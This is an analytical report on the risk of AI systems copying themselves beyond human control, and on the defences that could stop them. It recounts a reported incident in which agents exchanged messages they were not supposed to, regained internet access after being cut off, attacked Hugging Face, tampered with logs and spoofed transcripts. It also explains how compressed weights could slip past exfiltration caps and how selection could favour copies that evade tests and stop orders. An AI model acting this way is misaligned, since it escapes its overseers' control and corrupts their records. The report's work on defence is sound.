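Conficker still infected nearly a million computers six years after it appeared, but it did almost nothing on them because nobody was sending it commands. A population of AI copies could likewise last for years without causing a catastrophe. The 10,000 agents in the earlier fraud example would steal about $140 million a year, which would be a large crime problem but is less than 3% of the damage from the faulty CrowdStrike update.

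To do far more harm than that, the copies would need some advantage beyond the ability to survive, such as skills close to those of the best AI systems, a great deal of computing power, the ability to improve over time, or people working for them. One of these can partly make up for the lack of another. For example, a person could open accounts or repair machines for an AI that can't do so itself. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at the necessary level. For loss of control to happen, an AI would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures.

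### The case for a point of no return

Some people regard an AI that can replicate and adapt on its own as a point of no return. They argue that a population only has to survive in one place to spread again, and that any measure broad enough to reach every place would do too much damage. Switching off the internet would eventually starve cities, because deliveries of food and other goods depend on it. Restarting every server at the large hosting firms would miss weights saved on private computers. On this view, the first such AIs might be fairly harmless, and the danger would come from their descendants, because each attempt to remove them would leave behind the copies best at surviving. Ladish has similarly warned that nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI.

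This is a good argument that complete removal could become too expensive. Whether the surviving copies would cause a disaster depends on how fast they improve compared with everything around them. The argument gives little support for its assumption about this.

In a September 2026 essay quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He points to the Hugging Face incident and argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment (goals that differ from what people want) could have done catastrophic damage.

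In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called taking over the whole internet nearly impossible, partly because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. In the same article, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an AI swarm needs models and computing power, while an ordinary botnet costs little to run. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can cut it off, and if it uses an open-weight model, the attackers have to pay for the computing. Lee called this a leash that defenders have never had on a botnet. A worm that runs its model on the victims' own machines would be less constrained in this way, though it may be very slow.

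Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. That is a more plausible route than fraud to Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions, which is more than a thousand times what the 10,000 agents would steal to pay their rent. The CrowdStrike failure shows how much damage a single supplier can do even by accident. But such an attack could do most of its damage within days, so it would be nearly as bad even if defenders removed every copy the following week. Persistence would matter more if surviving copies could repeat these attacks faster than companies recovered from them.

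### Why others rank the threat lower

Critics reply that escaped copies would live on the fringes of society. The copies would have to hide, replace lost machines and find money, while AI companies train new models in huge data centres. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the companies' models with a small fraction of the computing power. Growing would help but make them easier to find. They could hide in separate clusters, as in METR's 2024 scenario, but combining their resources would then be harder. Even some people who think a human-level rogue AI would be hard to eliminate don't claim that it could get 5% of the world's AI chips. Critics usually make an exception for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, which might overcome all these difficulties.

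Competition could also keep the copies poor. Suppose a company legally rents computing power for $38 per agent per day and sells each agent's work for $60. Other companies will undercut it until a day's work sells for little more than $38. An escaped agent pays the same rent and has to spend, say, another $5 on staying hidden, so it loses money on honest work. The copies could still support themselves through crime or by hijacking hardware, where legitimate companies don't compete with them, but then the police and security firms would have a reason to look for them.

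In 2024, METR gave rogue replication lower priority than some other threats. But in its late-2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR treated rogue replication as one of two key precursors to an AI takeover. The other is AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for instance by making researchers more than ten times faster. As long as AI systems can do neither, METR thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low, though it acknowledges that one could happen in other ways.

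In the same evaluation, METR judged replication very unlikely for OpenAI agents developed over the following six months if progress stayed on trend. METR bases such forecasts on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, and the worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Even then, agents would probably fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. One such task was setting up a language model to keep running when hardware fails, which a lasting population of copies would need. Agents also tend to do worse in messy real situations than in tests. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors stocking a vending machine.

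Those six months ended in spring 2026, so the forecast doesn't cover newer models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally at that time. It concludes that they could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. The report isn't a fully independent audit, because the companies could withdraw silently and redact their private information.

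A company can still switch off a rogue deployment on its own systems, which it can't do with copies scattered over the internet. But a rogue deployment inside a company could do more harm while it lasted, because it might have access to the newest models, the best chips and the work of building the next AI. For this reason, some critics worry more about the millions of AI agents that people deploy on purpose than about escaped ones.

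### Slow replicators as an early sign

Anthropic's researchers, who ran the tests on TV boxes, expect slow replicators to come before faster ones. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) quotes their prediction of "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", including some outside human control. They see slow replicators as a "bellwether" for more aggressive ones that could break into better-defended machines. They think a realistic worst case might involve a mixture of models running on different hardware and spreading in different ways. Such a mixture would make one remedy much less likely to work on every copy.

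The faster replicators remain a projection. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, where copies could run much faster. In the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the research an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". In the same article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering after three months of revelations about rogue AI, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

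Bailey, who objected to the word "self-replicating", expects AI to change the economics of attack and defence, according to Bonifacic. This could be expensive even if no population of copies were permanent. If an AI could infect new devices for almost nothing, defenders would spend far more to clean each device, as was done in the Mirai trial, than the attacker would spend to infect another.

### Would selection favour the copies that are hardest to remove?

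The fear that later copies would become increasingly dangerous depends on selection, which works only on differences that new copies inherit. Exact copies of a weights file are identical, so the differences would have to come from further training or from changes to instructions, scaffolds or notes.

*Adaptive agentic worms are here*, a LessWrong post, suggests that changes outside a model's weights could matter a great deal. People became much more capable through culture and technology while their brains stayed mostly the same, and a swarm of agents could likewise try many prompts and scaffolds. The analogy has limits because human culture took thousands of years to develop, and better prompts and scaffolds can't give a small model every ability of a large one.

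Selection favours copies with fast net growth, which is the copying rate minus the removal rate. Suppose a population has 990 conspicuous copies, with a copying rate of 0.35 per day and a removal rate of 0.40, and 10 discreet ones, with rates of 0.10 and 0.05. The conspicuous group shrinks by about 5% a day, while the discreet group grows by about 5%. After 60 days there are about 49 conspicuous copies and 201 discreet ones. If nobody had removed any copies, the conspicuous ones would have multiplied much faster and kept their majority. Removal would therefore have left a population made up mostly of the copies that are hardest to find.

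But the copies that are hardest to find aren't necessarily the most dangerous. The discreet copies in this example spread less than a third as fast as the others. Copies that steal little and disturb nobody might outlast copies that empty bank accounts, because fewer people would look for them. Something similar happened with the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed over 99% of infected rabbits, but milder strains largely replaced it within a few years because rabbits that lived longer passed on more infections. The milder strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

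Selection can also undermine the tests that defenders rely on. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studies evolution in simple self-copying programs, once tried to stop his programs from evolving faster reproduction. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Although the programs had no ability to plan, they evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, so they passed the test and then multiplied quickly outside it. A stop order sent to AI copies could have a similar effect. If 99% of them obeyed it, all the remaining copies would be ones that ignore stop orders.

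### Would AI under human control stay ahead?

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that AI systems that serve people can use any strategy that works for rogue ones, as long as they are equally capable. The outcome should then depend mostly on who has more resources. People currently control almost all of the world's computing power, so they would have the advantage if the assumption holds.

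An escaped copy would also fall behind newer models if its weights stayed the same. METR compares its results with two trends, in which time horizons double every 7 months or, more recently, every 4 months. At those rates, if an AI escaped with the best weights in the world and never improved, the best models a year later would have time horizons about 3 to 8 times as long as its own. The copies could narrow this gap by switching to newer open-weight models, but they would still be behind whenever the best models were closed.

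More capable AI helps defenders only if they can use it where the copies are. A software company's AI might find a flaw and write a fix within an hour, but the fix won't reach a TV box that no longer receives updates. Some machines still have the 2007 flaw that Evooo1Bot exploits, and a lack of skilled defenders is unlikely to be the reason.

Defenders might also be unable to trust their best AI. If a model escapes because its goals are wrong, the copies still in the company's data centre have the same weights and may have the same goals. The company might then have to rely on older or weaker models, or on a competitor's.

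A scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of runaway AI progress, ended with a similar problem. When an AI went rogue, the players shut down AI systems internationally, including those that might have competed with it. A very capable AI was still hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably find a way to regain power. This was informed opinion about an imagined superintelligence, so it is little evidence about today's much weaker systems. The exercise does show that shutting down all AI at once can deprive defenders of systems that might have helped them against the rogue one.

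### Would a weak outbreak be a useful warning?

The players in Washington had about as clear a warning as possible but still needed a few months to secure everything. A real first outbreak would probably involve a much weaker AI and be easier to contain. It could reveal which defences fail, and it might lead people to patch or discard devices that a stronger replicator would otherwise use later.

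However, people might not treat it as a warning. A slow replicator on TV boxes would look a lot like a botnet, and botnets are common. Amodei, as quoted by Tom's Guide, says it is easy to dismiss the Hugging Face incident because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. If defenders cleaned up an outbreak quickly, many people might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, even if the cleanup succeeded mainly because the AI was not very capable.

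A warning is also less useful if the response is slow. If the best models' time horizons keep doubling every 4 to 7 months, they would become about 7 to 27 times as long in 19 months, which is how long it took before the Kimwolf seizure. The copies from the first outbreak wouldn't necessarily improve that much, but by then the authorities might be dealing with replicators built on much newer models.

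The first outbreak people notice may not be the first to happen, because people will usually find badly hidden copies sooner than well-hidden ones. Removing the badly hidden copies would therefore be weak evidence that defenders could find the others.

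## What could keep an AI from spreading in the first place?

An AI with closed weights can spread only if the weights leave the developer's data centre and other hardware runs them. Developers can guard the weights, cloud firms and chipmakers can control who uses the chips, and device makers can make their machines harder to break into. Most of these measures began as protection against human thieves and hackers, so some are poorly suited to stopping an AI that copies itself.

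### Guarding the weights

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic also plans to use decoys, fake weights that reveal an intruder who touches them, according to the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights and requires several people to approve access, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

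Anthropic designed the ASL-3 Standard to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Eight days before the release, it changed a footnote so that the standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Excluding insiders may be reasonable for a company that can't vet its staff as an intelligence agency would, but an AI agent that writes and runs code inside the company is more like an insider than an outside attacker.

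*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI against the most capable states, whose operations might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. The strongest models would run in "weight enclaves", sealed groups of machines that accept only approved code, inside a network with no outside connection. A person would have to carry any large transfer on encrypted drives. The non-profit task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, but no company has to follow it. The task force lists models that copy themselves out as a threat but has not yet included measures specifically against them, reasoning that defences against states would largely work against this threat too.

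Agents also need a secure box during training. After the Hugging Face incident, in which no weights left OpenAI, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

### Limiting how much data can leave

A cap on outgoing data can work even after other defences have failed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever the method. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version with the ASL-3 Standard, which blocks suspicious traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. It hopes eventually to set limits low enough to make stealing a model's weights unnoticed very difficult. Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody detects the attempt.

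With outbound data capped at 1 GB a day, the 744 GB file from the earlier examples would take two years to copy out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance that a thief finishes unnoticed as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days. The table assumes that p is 1% and that the thief can use the whole cap.

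| Model | File size | Days at 1 GB a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 744 GB | 744 | 0.06% |
| The same, 1.15 bits each | 107 GB | 107 | 34% |
| The same, 0.1 bits each | 9.3 GB | 9 | 91% |
| 26 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 13 GB | 13 | 88% |

The figure of 1.15 bits comes from an experiment in which Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, from 16 bits per parameter and then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its accuracy on a broad exam-style test ended up 1.6% lower than before. People who compress a model for everyday use can't compress it this much because it has to run in its compressed form, but a thief can repair the damage later by retraining it.

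It is less clear whether this works on much larger models. The 0.1-bit figure is extrapolated from how closely the compressed weights of Llama 3 70B matched the originals, not from what the model could still do. Brown and colleagues did test Qwen2-7B, which scored 48.5 at 1.52 bits, compared with about 70 uncompressed. They retrained it on only 50 million tokens, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

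The need for retraining also makes it harder for an AI to leave without help. A heavily compressed copy doesn't work properly when it arrives, so a person or another AI already outside has to retrain it on suitable chips.

A public service couldn't operate under a cap of 1 GB a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day through. At 500 GB a day, a thief who could disguise the 744 GB file as ordinary answers would need about a day and a half.

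Rinberg and colleagues propose a check for such disguised data. A language model generates its words partly at random, using a starting number that the company can record. A separate, trusted server can then rerun the calculation and check whether the model would have produced those words. In a test on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. For a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

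Compression would undo much of that gain. If the thief could also shrink the model 14-fold, as in the experiment on Qwen2-1.5B, 200 days would become about two weeks. The check also doesn't help if the model writes out its own weights, because the text then matches what the model would produce. A model can't normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to the files might be able to.

Companies could also reduce the traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having the strongest model only answer questions from a weaker one, within a strict budget of bits, while the weaker model writes the full reply to the customer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. These restrictions would be easier for a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues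 have in mind.

A cap doesn't prevent distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, mentions distillation as a possible way to recreate a model through ordinary use. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original. A personality self-replicator doesn't need distillation, because its 50 kilobytes of text would fit under any practical cap.

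### Controlling who can use the chips

Once an AI's weights have left the developer's computers, a cloud firm can still refuse to run them. Many firms ask for little more than an email address and a means of payment, but they could check identities as banks do. The models that Black and colleagues tested on RepliBench struggled to pass such checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train certain powerful AI models. The proposal appears never to have become a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

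An identity check would not stop a copy from running on a hijacked machine, and an AI could pay a person to open an account. A rule about large training runs would not cover a copy either, because it needs only eight or sixteen chips to run. If the rule covered every small customer, millions of people would have to hand over identity documents, which hackers could steal and governments could misuse. Customers who objected could go to a firm in a country without the rule, and so could an escaped AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments share more information about computing resources, which might make such moves easier to track.

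Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make the chip seem farther away but not nearer, as long as nobody has extracted its key. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. By the end of that year Nvidia had built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in.

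The bill is meant to catch chip smuggling, mainly to China. It would help less against a self-copying AI, because a copy could rent a server in Finland, for example, and the chips would still be where their owner says they are.

A stronger proposal is a chip that needs a digital licence, which expires unless an authority renews it. An ordinary remote off switch works only if its message reaches the chip, but this chip stops when no renewal arrives, so disconnecting it wouldn't keep it running for long. The authority would still have to know which chips were running copies of the AI. Otherwise it could stop the copies only by letting every licence expire, which would stop everybody else's work too.

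Nvidia strongly opposes remote off switches in its chips. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they would help hackers and hostile states, because anyone who got hold of the mechanism could use it. A government might also threaten to switch off a rival country's hospitals or banks. Foreign buyers already worry about this. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there. A rogue AI could also try to obtain the licensing keys and switch off the defenders' computers.

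Chips already in use are another difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that companies have to request them while a chip is still being designed. If a licensing rule applied only to chips made from 2028, it would not cover the roughly 550,000 chips in Colossus 2 or the used data-centre cards in hobbyists' homes.

### Making household devices safer

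Zhou and Freeman, who tested AI models on TV boxes, want manufacturers to leave fewer devices open to attack. NDTV quotes them citing the United Kingdom as an example. The country has banned default passwords on connected consumer devices since April 2024, so each device must have its own password or let the owner choose one. Manufacturers must also say how long they will provide security updates. Those that break the rules can face fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

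Safer defaults slow a replicator that spends most of its time looking for hosts. If half as many devices are open and it tries devices at random, it takes twice as long to find each one. A population that doubled every four days would then double every eight, and defenders could shrink it by keeping the average copy's lifetime below 11.5 days instead of 5.8. A shortage of hosts would delay the slow replicators in Anthropic's estimates less, because they would still spend days setting up the model on each device.

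The British rule doesn't set a minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer can comply by stating a short one. It also doesn't cover devices that people bought before it took effect. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which is due to apply in full from December 2027, generally requires at least five years of security updates. Both laws will probably be least effective for unbranded devices that people order cheaply from abroad, the kind Anthropic used in its tests.

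### Testing models before publishing their weights

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so the model has to be tested for the ability to replicate itself before release. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly argues for detecting this ability early, because the risks may be especially difficult to reverse.

A useful test would have to include what users could do to the model after release, so the testers would train away its refusals and give it a good scaffold. OpenAI did something like this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, but did not focus on replication. Even a thorough test can't cover scaffolds that people will invent a year later.

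A test also needs enough runs to detect a low success rate. If a model fails to replicate itself in every one of 30 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, by a common statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of runs. Qwen3.5-122B created later generations of copies at rates of 6% and 9%, so 30 failures wouldn't rule out rates like those. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 runs without a success. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed.

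There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and countries without large AI companies can adapt the model to their own languages. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called responsible openness essential for India and the Global South. Most of what researchers know about replication also comes from open-weight models, since outsiders can't copy the weights of closed ones. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

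Because Qwen3.6-27B is already available, a developer also has a good argument for publishing a model that is no better at replication than existing ones, but this argument doesn't cover a model that is clearly better. If each developer publishes a model only slightly better than the last one, the available models could become much more dangerous without anyone making a large decision.

The developers would also have to agree across borders, because a single release is enough to make a model available everywhere. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. There is some interest in China in testing for replication. Self-replication is one of the five risks the Shanghai AI Laboratory assesses in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

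Open weights also give closed models something to copy to other machines. Air and colleagues report that, of the agents in the Palisade experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 most often downloaded public weights instead of copying them from the host.

### Replication in company policies

An AI company can decide in advance that a model will need stronger protection once it reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI once treated the ability to self-replicate as such a threshold, but both have since given it less weight.

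The original version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, was partly about containing a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, quotes the policy as requiring ASL-3 protections if a model showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Without those protections ready, Anthropic had to pause training or delay deployment.

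Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would trigger further tests but would no longer require ASL-3 protections. The LessWrong post criticised the new version for mentioning replication only in a parenthesis, and for replacing "containment", which covers an AI that copies itself out, with "security", which is mostly about theft. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped replication from these thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic made three further updates by the end of May, and its summaries of them don't mention bringing it back. The summaries do say that Anthropic remains free to pause development when the policy doesn't require it.

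OpenAI's policy changed in a similar way. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked a "model autonomy" category that included the ability to survive and replicate. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI made replication a "research category" instead. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines these categories as areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it would develop tests and threat models for them, but they don't block a release.

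The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it isn't enough for a company to defend only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially with autonomous replication. Another post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the research categories but called for stronger security commitments, such as making it hard even for staff to download the model weights.

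One reasonable argument for the change is that a closed model can't copy itself if its weights are well protected, whatever its score on a replication test, so a company might improve safety more by strengthening that protection. But the companies made these changes while models' ability to replicate was improving quickly. Anthropic dropped the threshold the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, which later did best in Palisade's tests.

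OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework again covers part of this subject, under the name "loss of control". At the highest of its three loss-of-control levels, a model might "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That nearly describes a population of copies that survives a takedown. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it calls most of these levels exploratory and says they may change substantially.

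### What the law requires

California came close to requiring an off switch in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping a model's training and every copy and modified version of the model that the developer controlled. Cloud firms would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to shut down those customers' computing resources.

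The bill's wording about control was partly meant to protect developers of open-weight models, who can't stop a copy on somebody else's computer. It also excluded stolen copies and copies that an AI had set up on hijacked servers. No wording could have solved this, because a law can't make developers shut down copies they don't control. The bill could instead have banned the release of weights or made the machine's owner responsible, but the owner of a hijacked machine doesn't know the copy is there. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could have given the public a false sense of security.

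Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require a shutdown capability. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user, and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But loss of control and theft of weights count as such incidents only if they cause death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI that quietly copied itself to a hundred servers, unless the AI had deceived the developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

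The European Union covers replication more directly. A recital in its AI Act mentions the risk of models copying themselves, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control. The definition in OpenAI's framework follows the code's almost word for word in places but leaves out self-replication. Companies that sign the code must protect against models copying out their own weights and report any such escape within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act is binding, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under it since August 2026.

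The two laws may not cover the models that have replicated in tests. Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens calculations. Assuming Qwen3.6-27B was trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training took about 6.5 × 10^24 calculations. SB 53 starts at 10^26, about 15 times as much. The European rules for the riskiest models normally start at 10^25, although the Commission can add smaller ones.

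A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed a simpler rule in Beijing in March 2024, as one of several "red lines" for AI development. Under it, no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule has no legal force, but it is stricter than the American and European rules because it concerns what an AI is able to do and applies to AIs of any size. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself without human help in Palisade's four-machine run, so on a strict reading an AI that anyone can download has already crossed that line.

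## What could be done once copies are running in many places?

The closest real test so far came in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages they were not supposed to, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI calls this the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Stopping these agents was easier than stopping escaped copies would be, because the models behind them ran on OpenAI's own systems and the company could stop them all without asking anyone.

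### The Hugging Face incident

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that they don't need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity brings down an internal service, OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
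| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity on its own network and begins stopping the evaluation runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and starts containment. |
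| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

OpenAI had a working off switch throughout those weeks. On 27 June its on-call staff knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. Another team had noticed similar behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise how significant the messages were.

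OpenAI detected the attack on 19 July, eight days after it began. In that time, a population of copies that doubles every two days would grow sixteenfold.

The repairs of early July didn't last long either. They closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but they didn't remove what the model behind the later attack had already learned while training with the message board and internet access available. Its agents built a new message board a day after the evaluations resumed.

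OpenAI then stopped the runs, quarantined the research model's weights and delayed training of its most advanced models. A company can do this quickly when it owns the machines. Coordinating with one other company was harder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

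METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so responders can't trust the records that agents leave behind without checking them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at 7–13 July, so they did not independently assess the decision of 27 June or the response after the attack.

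### Measures against individual copies

If copies were running on other people's machines, defenders would have to combine several measures to remove copies faster than new ones appeared. Each measure would slow the copying, speed up removal, or reduce the number of copies that survive a single takedown.

| Measure | Effect on the population | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by hosting firms and internet providers | Raises the removal rate, if someone acts on the alert | Copies on machines nobody monitors |
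| Shared indicators | Raise the removal rate at every firm that uses them | Copies that look different or resemble lawful use |
| Quarantine by internet providers | Lowers the copying rate at once, then raises the removal rate as owners clean their devices | Copies in data centres |
| Cutting off hosted models | Stops many agents at once | Copies with their own weights, or with access to another provider |
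| Closing accounts and blocking payments | Lowers the copying rate, then raises the removal rate as the rent runs out | Copies on hijacked machines |
| Coordinated takedown | Removes a large share at once but leaves both rates unchanged | Stored copies, and machines outside the participants' reach |

Firms could share indicators, which are recognisable traces such as a file's digital fingerprint or an address that infected machines contact. If each firm has to find the copies by itself and takes 10 days to find half of them, removal is too slow to stop a population that doubles every two days. If one firm shared an indicator that let the others find half of their copies within a day, the population would halve every two days instead.

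Open-weight models make good indicators harder to find. The fingerprint of an unaltered weights file would identify a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, but it would also match the files of everyone who uses that model lawfully. Firms would need to look for something more specific, such as the copy's scaffold or network traffic, both of which it can change more easily than its weights.

A few uncooperative hosts can also keep the population of copies growing. Suppose firms with 80% of the suitable machines stop every new copy immediately, while the remaining firms never stop any. If the copies choose machines at random, only one in five attempts produces a lasting copy, so the population doubles every ten days instead of every two. Better detection at the cooperative firms wouldn't slow this further, because they already stop every copy. If the copies learn to avoid those firms, they could go back to doubling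 every two days until they run out of machines at the other firms.

A quarantined copy may keep running on a home device until someone removes it, but it can't easily spread from there. In the Mirai trial, quarantine also shortened infections considerably. A home internet provider can't quarantine a server in a data centre, so the hosting firm would have to disconnect the customer.

The effect of blocking payments depends on how the copies pay. A server rented by the hour could stop almost immediately. If the copies pay a month in advance and their payment dates are spread evenly through the month, half of them will still be running 15 days after their money is cut off, but they couldn't rent more machines. Banks can freeze accounts, and companies that issue dollar-linked digital tokens can often freeze those too, but no company can freeze bitcoin held in a private wallet.

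Once there are many copies, the thoroughness of a coordinated takedown affects how many there are later more than its speed does. Suppose defenders could stop 90% of 1,000 copies today, or spend a week recruiting more firms and then stop 99%. If they act today, the 100 survivors will grow to about 1,130 in a week. If they wait, the population will first grow to about 11,300, but only about 113 copies will survive the takedown.

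Waiting is still risky, because more than ten times as many copies would be running by the end of the week, and they could do serious damage or spread to places that are harder to reach. If there are only a handful of copies, acting immediately is usually better because defenders have a good chance of stopping them all. Defenders would have to estimate the number of copies before choosing, and in a real outbreak they might be badly wrong.

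### Nuclear pulses in the atmosphere

Some people have suggested much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed that the AI had already spread widely, or soon would, and posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Vermeer told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

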